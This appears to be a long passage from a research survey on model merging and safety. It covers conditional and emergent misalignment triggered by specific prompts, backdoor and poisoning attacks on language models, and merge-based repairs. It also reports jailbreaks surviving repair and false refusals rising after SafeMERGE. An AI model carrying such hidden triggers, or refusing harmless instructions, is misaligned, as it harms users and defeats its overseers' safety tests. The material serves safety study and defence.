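Kong and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring each round on a fresh set of prompts. They prove that a worse candidate's chance of surviving by luck falls exponentially with the number of rounds. The proof assumes that later prompts resemble earlier ones, and they make no claim about attacks or unfamiliar topics. They also warn that a search can exploit errors in the scoring models, so a higher score need not mean better alignment. A second type of judge agreed closely with their scores on the test prompts. *EvoPref* (2026), which also uses evolution to find aligned models, gives a similar warning about its own scoring models, including Llama Guard.

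Even a perfect refusal score would not measure other kinds of misalignment. In the procedure above, a parent with emergent misalignment could supply the target refusals, because such models can still refuse harmful requests. To detect emergent misalignment, the score would also need to cover answers to harmless, open-ended questions.

### Newer search methods

Five systems from 2025 and 2026 change how the search creates or scores its merges. None of their listed benchmarks tests models on harmful requests.

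*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) introduced M2N2, which keeps a collection of models and merges two at a time. It splits both models at a random point and mixes them in one proportion before that point and another after it. Each test example carries a limited reward that is shared among all the models that solve it, so a model with a rare skill gets more reward. M2N2 also pairs models that succeed on different examples. A model that was alone in refusing harmful requests would get more reward for its refusals only if the examples included such requests.

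A merged model can keep skills that the search doesn't score. Abrantes and colleagues merged image generators using only Japanese captions, and the merged model still understood English. Three of the four parents worked mainly in English, so this fits the general pattern that merging preserves what most parents share. Refusal might also survive if most parents have it.

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Family*, search over 14 settings, screen candidates with a substitute score that takes little compute, and test only the most promising ones on reasoning. They limit each mixing ratio to between 0.05 and 0.95, which should keep the search from giving either parent a negative share. Their main model scored 86.9% on a graduate-level science test, against 85.5% for the parent it was based on. They also use finished merges as parents for new merges. If the first merge has lost some of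 its refusals, the next search starts from that weaker model, and a reasoning score will not reveal the loss.

In *Model Merging to Evolution*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) present MERGEvolve, which starts from a merge, adds random noise to all its weights and keeps the directions that improve the score. The resulting model can lie outside every possible combination of the parents. The paper describes earlier evolutionary merging as confined to weighted averages, whose coefficients add up to 1, although the Japanese merge's coefficients added up to nearly 2.

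The noise in each MERGEvolve trial has a standard deviation of 0.001 per weight. Chen and colleagues found that noise ten times as large left Qwen2.5-7B's refusals intact in most random directions. That finding may not apply to MERGEvolve, because its search is not random but keeps the directions that raise its score, and because it used a different model, Gemma-2-2B.

Adding another goal to the score can also affect safety indirectly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging*, reward merges for having more weights at zero and test them on maths and multilingual questions. Pruning can destroy refusal if it removes the few weights that refusal depends on. Zhang and colleagues remove the smallest weights, which may do less harm, but maths scores would not show whether it does.

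Scoring safety alongside capability no longer needs special software. *Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) describes a free library with 19 evolutionary algorithms that can optimise several scores at once, including scores that users write themselves. By the paper's comparison, MergeKit's built-in search offered one algorithm and supported neither multiple goals nor user-written scores. A Mergenetic user could therefore make the refusal rate a separate goal and see how much capability a merge loses for each gain in safety. The published examples cover only languages and maths, and one scores each merge on just 100 problems so that the search can run on a home computer's graphics card.

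## Misbehaviour that appears only with certain prompts

A merged model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time may have a small chance of doing so on every prompt, or it may always answer one prompt in a hundred harmfully and the rest safely. The average rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, a user whose work involves the rare prompts would get a harmful answer every time they entered one.

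Standard tests easily catch a model that has a small chance of misbehaving on every prompt, but they usually miss one that misbehaves only on certain rare prompts. A typical test for broad misalignment asks eight questions 100 times each. If every prompt carries a 1% risk, the 800 answers should include about eight harmful ones, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 3,000. If the harm comes from one prompt in a hundred, there is a 92% chance (0.99⁸) that none of the eight questions is such a prompt and the test misses the problem. Asking 800 different questions once each would catch both kinds of model, as long as the questions covered what people ask in practice.

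So when merging lowers a misalignment rate from 30% to 1%, the average does not reveal which kind of model is left.

### Conditional misalignment

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models that seemed free of emergent misalignment still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the harmful training data. They call this conditional misalignment. They tested three remedies: mixing harmless examples into the harmful training data, fine-tuning on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour expected. With these remedies, misaligned answers to ordinary questions fell close to zero in most experiments.

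In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipe collections in which every fish recipe contained something poisonous and every other recipe was safe. They then asked the usual eight questions in plain and nautical versions. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, but never to the plain versions of these questions. GPT-4.1's misalignment was less confined to nautical prompts, and some of its answers to plain questions were misaligned even when 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

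Another experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. The cue was a system prompt, harmless in itself, that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers in this and other experiments.

| Training data | Model | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
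| | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.4 |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1 |
| Wrong trivia answers with an inoculation prompt | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 21.6 |

Cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the training data barely changed GPT-4o's rate of misalignment when the prompt contained the cue, and some misalignment remained even at 5%.

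Fine-tuning on harmless chat afterwards worked far better. The remaining 0.4% is about ten answers in 2,400, on two of the eight questions, so this result alone is weak evidence of a practical danger. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a larger Anthropic study, in which safety training on chat-style prompts removed misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

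Inoculation prompting can leave behind misbehaviour that certain prompts bring back. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer personal questions as Hitler would, but only when the prompt asked for a particular format. Given that format, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. When they repeated the training with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, the rate fell to 1% or less in seven of ten models. Giving the models that instruction again raised it to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. Broad misalignment changed much less, from 6% without the instruction to 13% with it.

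A prompt's wording is a poor guide to whether it will trigger misbehaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that suppressed behaviour is more likely to return when a prompt produces internal activations like those from the inoculation prompt, even if the two prompts are worded differently.

It also matters whether a model learns the bad behaviour from its own answers or another model's. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong trivia answers instead of another model's, misalignment under the exact inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%, and similar or opposite prompts no longer triggered it. In Anthropic's study, inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where a model also learns from its own answers. But the misalignment tests in that study did not include the inoculation prompt, so they could have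 missed misbehaviour that depends on it.

Misalignment can be confined to certain prompts even when the training data contains no harmless examples. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* describes models from three families that were trained only on harmful examples containing a trigger. Their misalignment still appeared mostly when the trigger was present. Measured misalignment also depends on how the models are tested. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement over whether harmless data helps to the length of the test questions, because longer questions substantially changed the measured rates in two Qwen models.

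### Diluting data and diluting weights

These experiments diluted training data, and a training set with 80% harmless examples is not equivalent to a merge in which a harmless parent has an 80% share. Training on mixed data rewards a model for telling the two kinds of prompt apart, because it can then fit both. Averaging weights involves no training, so nothing pushes the merged model to learn that distinction. In the linear approximation, averaging with a parent that lacks the trait shrinks the trait's effect on the logits by the same factor on every prompt.

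A merged model can still inherit a parent's tendency to misbehave more on some prompts than on others. After GPT-4o was trained only on insecure code, 20% of its answers to ordinary prompts were misaligned, compared with 65% of its answers to prompts with coding cues. Suppose a model with these rates came from a base with a logit of −6 for a misaligned answer on either kind of prompt. Giving a harmless parent a 25% share of the merge would lower the rates to 7% and 26%, and equal shares would lower them to 2.4% and 6.4%. A test without coding cues would still understate the remaining risk.

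Nobody appears to have published a test of this prediction on merged models. Zhou and Rodolà came closest when they found that narrow harm outlasted broad misalignment. Their medical and financial questions worked much like the nautical ones in the recipe experiment, so the harm that survived could be narrow bad advice, broad misalignment that a medical or financial setting brings out, or both. A clearer test would use questions about unrelated subjects, written in the format of the harmful training data, and compare the merged model's answers with those of its parents.

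A conditionally misaligned parent is also hard to recognise. It can pass the usual tests, so someone might choose it as the harmless partner.

### Merging as a defence against backdoors

There is more evidence on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker ties to a trigger, such as a rare word. The attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the answer they want. The model then works normally until the trigger appears.

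In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) proposed merging models to remove backdoors. They mostly used the early language model BERT, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. They made five backdoored versions, each with a different kind of trigger, and averaged them with one another or with a clean version. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each trigger produced the attacker's answer.

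| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | With one clean model | Five backdoored models | All six models | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Unusual sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Substituted synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| Words linked to one label | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

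The last column is a practical minimum, because even a clean model misclassifies some of the altered reviews. Merging all six models brought every attack's success rate to within about 11 points of that minimum, while accuracy on normal reviews stayed at about 93%. Merging the five backdoored models with each other worked better than merging any one of them with the clean model.

All six parent models can judge reviews, but only one responds strongly to each trigger. These trigger responses fade in the same way as the unshared artificial shortcuts that Zaman and colleagues studied in BERT, some of which depended on special tokens and were effectively backdoors.

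A more strongly trained backdoor should survive averaging better, and the experiments support this. In one experiment, Arora and colleagues merged a backdoored model trained for nine passes through its data with a clean model trained for three, and the merged model still gave the attacker's answer 67% of the time.

The attack's success also depended on which models were merged. Merging the model that had the rare-word backdoor with a clean one trained on IMDB film reviews left the attack working 99.5% of the time. Adding two more clean models, trained on Yelp and Amazon reviews, cut this to 13.1%.

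The defence also worked on some models that generate text. One backdoored model produced the attacker's chosen string 98.5% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger, and merging it with a clean model cut this to 2%. These results come from specific planted triggers, and a broad tendency towards misalignment might fade at a different rate.

### Later limits on the defence

Plain averaging protects less when only two models are available. In *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) merged a clean review classifier with one containing a rare-word backdoor. The attack worked 39% of the time after averaging and 69% after a TIES merge. In earlier work with six parents, Arora and colleagues found almost no difference between the two merging methods. The later result fits TIES's tendency to keep a large change from one parent intact.

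Li and colleagues reduced the rate to 12% by taking each component of the network whole from one parent or the other. They reason that a backdoor depends on several components working together, so replacing some of them breaks the connection. They also found that averaging becomes less effective when several parents contain the same backdoor, because averaging preserves traits that the parents share.

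Merging models trained for different tasks can also preserve backdoors. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) merged six image classifiers, each trained for a different task. Two of the classifiers had backdoors. Under the best existing merge rule, the attacks still worked more than 70% of the time on the two affected tasks. They also became more successful on tasks whose parent models were clean. The team's own defence lowered attack success by a further 2 to 10 points across their experiments and reduced accuracy by about 1%.

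The BERT results probably differ because the film-review classifiers were all trained on the same task, so averaging could weaken anything they did not share, including a backdoor, without losing accuracy. In a multi-task merge, only one parent is trained on each task, and a merge rule that preserves that parent's skill may also preserve its backdoor.

### Why safe parents do not certify a merge

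Tests of the parent models can overstate or understate the risk in the merge. A parent with a working backdoor can produce a merge in which the trigger hardly works. *From Purity to Peril*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, reports an attack in which parents that seem harmless on their own form a backdoored model when merged. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that an audit of one parent applies to the merge only if the other parents already share the behaviour in question. People who merge independently trained models usually can't assume that.

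The merged model itself therefore needs testing, and it needs retesting after any change to its parents, their shares or the merge rule. About 300 different prompts, drawn at random from normal use, give a 95% chance of including at least one of a type that occurs once in 100 prompts. For a type that occurs once in 10,000, it takes about 30,000. Even that many would probably miss a trigger that an attacker chose because nobody uses it by accident, and they would not measure how well the model resists reworded requests.

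If testers know what data the parent models were trained on, they can narrow the search for triggers by using its subjects, formats and system prompts in their tests. For a merge with a coding parent, that means asking general questions inside code templates as well as in plain English. But many public models come with little information about their training data. Dubiński and colleagues think testers of these models are unlikely to guess the right triggers, and that testing every possible one may be impractical.

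## Using an aligned model to restore safety

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data, such as conversations between doctors and patients, can weaken its refusals. The developer usually still has an aligned version of the model and can merge it with the fine-tuned one, which is the unsafe parent in this case. The merge's success depends on how much refusal it regains and how much of the new skill it loses.

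### Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning

The simplest repair uses only the chat model and its fine-tuned version. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, average the two:

θ_merge = (1−λ)θ_chat + λθ_fine-tuned

Here λ is the fine-tuned model's share, and the chat model is also the base.

They trained adapters for four tasks on three chat models, with three random seeds each. They tried shares from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the share with the best task score on validation data, without considering safety. The table shows six of the 12 task and model combinations, with task scores in percent and harmful-response rates on the 330 requests in HEx-PHI.

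| Model and task | Task: chat | Task: fine-tuned | Task: merge | Harmful: chat | Harmful: fine-tuned | Harmful: merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, medical answers | 52.4 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 1.2 | 38.9 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 61.3 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, code | 71.6 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 1.2 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 24.2 | 65.9 | 67.0 | 9.1 | 17.9 | 12.3 |
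| Qwen2.5-7B, tool use | 93.6 | 93.7 | 94.9 | 9.1 | 8.1 | 9.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, code | 52.0 | 52.6 | 53.0 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 3.0 |

Merging lowered the harmful-response rate in 10 of the 12 combinations. In the other two, fine-tuning had done almost no damage. The merged model also beat the fine-tuned model on the fine-tuning task in nine cases, and Llama regained most of the general instruction-following ability it had lost.

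Merging the fine-tuned medical model with an aligned model reduced the damage more than proportionally. The rate on AdvBench fell from 30.1% to 0.3%. If it had fallen in proportion to the fine-tuned model's share of the merge, it would have been at least 3.0%, since the smallest share tested was 0.1.

But choosing the share by task score alone is risky. SLERP and DARE merges of the same medical model scored at most half a point higher on the task than the linear merge, yet they still answered 24% and 23% of the HEx-PHI requests harmfully, compared with 4% for the linear merge. At equal shares, the three merging rules should give similar results for models this close together, so selecting by validation score probably led to a larger fine-tuned share under SLERP and DARE.

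### Adding an alignment vector to a domain vector

Many specialist models come from a pretrained model that never had safety training. For these, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, propose MergeAlign. It measures two task vectors from the pretrained base, one to the specialist and one to the chat model, and adds both at full strength:

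θ_merge = θ_base + τ_domain + τ_alignment

The coefficients add up to 2 and the base has a share of −1, so the merge is not an average. It moves away from the base, which should help because this base is unsafe.

Thakkar and colleagues tested the method on medicine and finance specialists built from Llama-3-8B, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the aligned parent. The safety columns show the percentage of safe answers to 659 prompts from a red-teaming collection, which is intended to provoke harmful answers. Accuracy is an average over five tests in each field.

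| Model | Medicine accuracy | Medicine safety | Finance accuracy | Finance safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base | 51.6 | 22.6 | 68.9 | 22.6 |
| Specialist | 61.4 | 29.7 | 74.5 | 53.0 |
| Chat model | 58.1 | 98.8 | 70.8 | 98.8 |
| SLERP merge | 62.2 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 92.4 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 98.3 | 74.1 | 97.9 |

On BeaverTails, both MergeAlign models gave safe answers 99.7% of the time, up from 68% for the medicine specialist and 80% for the finance one.

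The logit approximation gives roughly the right figures. It converts the red-teaming scores of the medicine specialist, chat model and base model to logits, adds the first two and subtracts the third, and predicts 99.2% safe answers. An equal average of the specialist and chat model would give about 85%.

The average accuracy scores hide larger changes on individual tests. The finance merge lost seven points on conversational questions about financial data and gained nine on a sentiment test. The chat model's average was already within four points of each specialist's, so the averages had little room to fall.

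Additional safety training was less effective than MergeAlign. Thakkar and colleagues trained all the medicine specialist's weights on examples of preferred and rejected answers, which raised its BeaverTails score to 89.6% but lowered its medical accuracy to 58.6%. MergeAlign had mixed results with Qwen2.5 models. It made a coding specialist safer with little loss of skill, but a mathematics merge lost both safety and mathematical skill. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that reasoning is more sensitive to changes in the weights.

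### Merging only some layers

If fine-tuning damages safety in only some parts of a network, a repair could leave the rest alone. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, apply this idea to adapters. They first train a second adapter on harmful requests paired with safe replies. For each weight matrix i that has an adapter, they then subtract the pretrained weights from the chat model's:

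V_i = W_chat,i − W_pretrained,i

The columns of V_i span the directions in which alignment training changed that matrix. The next step projects the fine-tuned adapter's change, ΔW_i, onto those directions and measures how far the result still points the same way:

ρ_i = cos(ΔW_i, V_iV_iᵀΔW_i)

If ρ_i falls below a threshold, usually about 0.7, SafeMERGE treats the matrix as unsafe and mixes in the safe adapter:

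ΔW_merge,i = αΔW_fine-tuned,i + (1−α)ΔW_safe,i

The method merged 28 of 64 matrices in Llama-2 and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models, and it keeps the fine-tuned change in the rest. The fine-tuned adapter's share of each merge, α, was typically 0.7 or 0.8.

The next table gives results after fine-tuning on school mathematics. The harmful-response rates come from DirectHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests.

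| Model | Maths: chat | Maths: fine-tuned | Maths: merge | Harmful: chat | Harmful: fine-tuned | Harmful: merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 58.4 | 70.1 | 72.9 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 |

Results were similar on biomedical questions and three sets of telecoms data. Three of the four merges in the table were safer than the original chat model because of the extra safety training. The safe Llama-3.1 model, for example, had a harmful-response rate of about 6%. That model had a share of only 0.2 in every matrix, so if harm fell in proportion to its share, the merged model's rate would be 24%. One merge had a rate of 8.8%, far below that.

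It is less clear whether the cosine test finds the unsafe matrices. Reversing the sign of ΔW_i leaves ρ_i unchanged, so a change that undid alignment training would get the same score as one that repeated it. Djuhera and colleagues compared their test with choosing matrices by the size of the change. Choosing by size cut Llama-3.1's maths score to 42%, far below the scores of both the chat model and the fine-tuned one. The choice of matrices alone is hard to accept as the explanation for such a low score. Merging the same number of randomly chosen matrices would be a better control.

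The SafeMERGE paper reports that its method beats that of Farn and colleagues. But the formula it gives for their method adds half the chat model's weights to the fine-tuned model's full weights instead of averaging the two, so the comparison does not settle which method is better.

The researchers tuned the settings on the same harmful requests they used for the final scores. When they repeated the tuning for one model on a separate fifth of the data, they got about the same threshold and similar results.

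### Separating the weights that matter to each parent

LED-Merging selects even more finely, choosing individual weights. Ma, Liu and colleagues estimate how much each weight matters for a skill by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss on example questions and answers. They keep only the weights in each task vector that matter in both the base and the fine-tuned model, discard any weight selected from two parents, and add the rest to the base.

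The Mistral merge had a harmful-response rate of 16%, at least 30 points lower than its chat and mathematics parents. But it solved only 50% of the GSM8K problems, the same as the chat parent and well below the mathematics parent's 75%. Without the step that discards shared weights, the merge solved 73% but had a harmful-response rate of 63%. Most of the safety gain therefore came with the loss of the mathematical skill the merge was meant to add.

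A Llama merge with a coding specialist did better. Its harmful-response rate was 15%, below the chat parent's 21.5%, and it passed 38% of the problems in one coding test, compared with 43% for the specialist. The merge with a mathematics specialist scored 50% on GSM8K, about 30 percentage points lower than either parent.

### What each method needs

| Method | Aligned source | Safety examples | Settings to choose |
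|---|---|---|---|
| Farn and colleagues | The chat model before fine-tuning | None | One share |
| MergeAlign | A chat model from the same pretrained base | None | None, since both coefficients are 1 |
| SafeMERGE | A chat model and a safety-trained adapter | 100 to 2,500, to train the adapter | A share and a threshold |
| LED-Merging | A chat model | Some, to find the weights that matter | A coefficient and a fraction of weights for each parent |

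MergeAlign and SafeMERGE also need the pretrained base, which some developers never release. Averaging is the natural first choice for someone who has just fine-tuned a chat model, because they already have everything it needs. SafeMERGE makes more sense when the chat model is not very safe, as with Qwen-2, because simple averaging then has no safer model to average with. Safety data can also guide a search for merge coefficients, as Hammoud and colleagues show.

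### Why a repair can work when another merge fails

The same merge can appear to improve or reduce safety, depending on which original model it is compared with. Averaging Farn and colleagues' medical model with a chat model cut the medical model's harmful-response rate from 39% to 4%, but that is still more than three times the chat model's rate.

How much alignment survives also depends on which model the task vectors are measured from. Hammoud and colleagues merged a Llama-3 chat model with a biomedical specialist, much as MergeAlign does, but their hand-tuned merges gave safe answers only 82% to 89% of the time. They measured the specialist's task vector from the chat model. If a specialist comes from the pretrained model, that vector equals τ_domain − τ_alignment, so adding 40% of it also subtracts 40% of the alignment vector. MergeAlign measures both vectors from the pretrained model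 and keeps the alignment vector whole. The two studies used different specialists and judges, so the formula may not explain the entire difference in safety.

The size and direction of the damage also matter. Farn and colleagues mostly used small adapters trained for 500 steps on harmless data. This training may move a model only just outside the chat model's safety basin, and shrinking the change can bring it back. A parent deliberately trained to comply with harmful requests may have moved much further in a harmful direction.

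Finally, the aligned parent has to refuse harmful requests by a wide margin, because a merge leans towards the more confident parent. The Llama-3 chat model in MergeAlign met this condition, while the Mistral chat models in several of the failed merges did not. Thakkar and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on having a nearly perfect aligned parent.

### Stronger tests

The main objection to these results is that all four methods were judged by whether models refused fixed harmful requests. Neither Farn and colleagues nor Djuhera and colleagues tested jailbreaks. A repair could restore refusals of these requests while leaving the model easy to jailbreak.

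Ma and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of SafeMERGE, which removes the changes to suspect layers without adding a safe adapter. They applied it to a merge of Qwen2.5-7B with an uncensored model. The repaired merge refused plain requests about as often as the Qwen base. But an attack that wraps requests in fictional or expert roles still succeeded about three times in four, as it did against the base, so the repair undid the harm from merging without fixing the base model's existing weakness. Their own method, which removes only the part of a task vector that overlaps with changes that remove refusals, did worse on Mistral. It restored refusals of plain requests to the base's level, but a different automated attack still succeeded more often than it did against the base.

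*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results against attacks. Its method, SPECTRA, takes the internal direction associated with refusal in the chat model and strengthens it in the fine-tuned model's weights, rather than averaging the models. The researchers tested it on five specialists with an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request, and ran the search again on the repaired models. The attack's success rate fell from 36% to 0% and from 66% to 1% on two Gemma specialists, and from 31% to 6%, 66% to 43% and 62% to 47% on three Llama-2 specialists. Information from an aligned model can therefore restore some resistance to attack, though nobody appears to have run the same test on MergeAlign or the full version of SafeMERGE.

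Chhabra and colleagues also found that safety tests using general requests can miss harm in a specialist model's own field. Before any repair, the medical Llama-2 model gave harmful answers to none of 100 general requests but to 29% of harmful medical requests. The finance Gemma model gave harmful answers to 21% of general requests and 72% of harmful finance requests. SPECTRA lowered the medical rate to 12% and the finance rate to 7%. Thakkar and colleagues list field-specific safety tests as future work for MergeAlign.

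Repairs can also make a model refuse too much. Chhabra and colleagues gave 1,000 harmless instructions to each of their five specialist models before and after applying SafeMERGE, and false refusals rose by 11 to 19 percentage points. With SPECTRA, the rival method they were promoting, the average rise was 0.2 points. Their SafeMERGE result is hard to reconcile with Djuhera and colleagues' finding that the method left general instruction-following almost unchanged. The two teams used different fine-tuned models, so a comparison on the same models would help.

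None of these tests measures whether a repaired model gives harmful answers to harmless questions. Zhou and Rodolà showed that merging with an aligned adapter can remove emergent misalignment, but bad advice in the parent's field usually lasted longer. A refusal test would detect neither the emergent misalignment nor the bad advice.

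## Whose goals a merged model has

A refusal rate measures how often a merged model refuses one kind of request, but it doesn't show what goal the model has, if any. Suppose a developer merges two shopping assistants, one trained to find the cheapest product and the other to find the product with the lowest emissions. When the same product is best on both counts, both parents recommend it. The merged model could therefore pass many such tests without showing whether it inherited either goal.

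### What counts as evidence of a goal

Choices where the parents' goals conflict are the most informative. If the cheapest kettle is not the greenest, the merged model has to favour price, favour the environment, or compromise. One such choice could be an accident, so testers would need to see the same pattern for other purchases, such as fridges and flights, when the request is reworded, when the list is reordered, and when nobody seems to be checking.

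The choice should also change when something relevant to the goal changes. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) used this idea to compare image classifiers in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They altered one attribute of a picture, such as its background, and checked whether the model's predictions got worse. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same alterations leave both unaffected. For the shopping assistant, a tester could raise the price of the recommended kettle and change nothing else. A model that aims for the lowest price should then recommend a different kettle.

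*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) uses a much looser definition. It treats a goal as a probability distribution over outcomes, so a model favours whatever it is likely to produce. This makes goals easy to calculate with, but it means every language model has a goal, even one that always recommends the first item on a list. Having a goal by this definition therefore doesn't show whether a particular merge has one in the stricter sense.

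There are four main possibilities for the merged assistant.

| Possibility | Choices that would favour it |
|---|---|
| One parent's goal | It recommends the cheapest product of every kind, even when a slightly dearer one has far lower emissions |
| A compromise | It accepts a higher price for lower emissions, at a roughly constant rate |
| Different goals in different contexts | It recommends the cheapest groceries but the greenest flights, however the user words the request |
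| No coherent goal | Its choice depends on the order of the list, or it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A |

Testers have to look at individual choices to tell these possibilities apart, because average scores can't. A merged model that always recommends a middling kettle could have the same average price and emissions as one that recommends the cheapest kettle half the time and the greenest the other half.

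### A choice among three kettles

The geometric mean derived earlier predicts how the equal merge will behave. Suppose the shop sells a cheap kettle, a green one and one in between. Each parent recommends its favourite 60% of the time, the middle kettle 39% of the time and the other parent's favourite 1% of the time.

| | Cheapest | Middle | Greenest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
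| Parent B | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Equal merge (geometric mean) | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Coin toss between parents (arithmetic mean) | 0.305 | 0.39 | 0.305 |

For the cheapest and greenest kettles, the geometric mean is √(0.60 × 0.01), or 0.077. For the middle one it is 0.39. Dividing each by their total of 0.545 gives the merge's probabilities. The merge recommends the middle kettle about 72% of the time, although neither parent ranks it first. The coin toss also picks the middle kettle most often, but only 39% of the time, so a tester would need to measure how often the merge picks it to tell the two apart.

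There is a good reason to call this a compromise. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, consider models trained to earn a reward R with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. Fully optimised, such a model has the form:

π_i(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(R_i(y)/β)

Taking the geometric mean of two such models averages the rewards in the exponent:

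π_A(y)^½ · π_B(y)^½ ∝ π_base(y) · exp((½R_A(y) + ½R_B(y))/β)

This is the model that training on the average of the two rewards would produce. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) contains a similar derivation. In the kettle example, if the base model gives all three options equal probability and β is 1, the logarithms of the parents' probabilities can serve as their rewards. The average reward is −0.94 for the middle kettle and −2.56 for each of the other two, so the merged model is most likely to choose the middle one.

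The compromise is even only if both parents were trained with the same penalty strength, β. If parent A were trained with half the β, its reward would count twice as much in the merge, because the exponent contains R_A/β_A. Penalty strength is a training setting and doesn't necessarily reflect how important anyone thinks the goal is.

### Why a real merge may choose differently

The prediction depends heavily on how low a probability each parent gives the other's favourite. With probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the equal merge would recommend the middle kettle only 38% of the time. If the smallest probability were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, with the difference added to the middle option, it would do so 96% of the time. A test of 100 recommendations could hardly distinguish a parent at 0.01 from one at 0.0001. If the shop sold only the cheapest and greenest kettles, the merge would recommend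 each half the time, which looks less like a compromise.

The middle option also need not be a compromise between the parents' goals. The geometric mean favours outputs that have reasonable probability under both parents, which could include a refusal to recommend anything, or a kettle that is neither cheap nor green but appears in both parents' training data.

Real merges average weights, which only approximates averaging the parents' logits at each token. A merged travel assistant might begin with one parent's plan, then continue with steps that suit the other's. Each step could be a reasonable compromise even if the whole trip served neither parent's goal. If one parent's task vector is much longer, it could also override the other's choices, and the merged model would then appear to have only that parent's goal.

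### Models trained for different rewards

The best evidence for compromise comes from Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*. They started from an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B and used reinforcement learning to train one adapter for each of two rewards. In a news summary task, one reward favoured complete summaries and the other factual ones. They then averaged the two adapters' weights in different proportions.

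The merges scored above the straight line between the parents' scores, so each gain in one reward came with a smaller loss in the other than proportional averaging would predict. They also did about as well as models trained directly on weighted sums of the rewards. On a measure of how far a set of models falls short of the ideal, merging scored 0.367 and direct training 0.340 for news articles. For Reddit posts, merging scored 1.176 and direct training 1.186.

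Choosing one parent at random to answer each prompt would put the average scores exactly on the straight line, so these merges did better than that. They may have compromised between the parents' goals within each answer, or merging may have improved quality in general, as averaging similar models often does. In one of the paper's experiments with image generators, giving a second parent a share of 0.1 or 0.2 raised the score on the first parent's own reward.

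Most of the language rewards did not conflict much. For several tasks, both reward models scored answers on whether they were adequate, and differed mainly in how they were built. The conflict was clearer for two simulated walking robots, where one reward counted only speed and the other also penalised forceful movements. The merged models balanced speed and caution, though a robot trained on a reward halfway between the two did slightly better.

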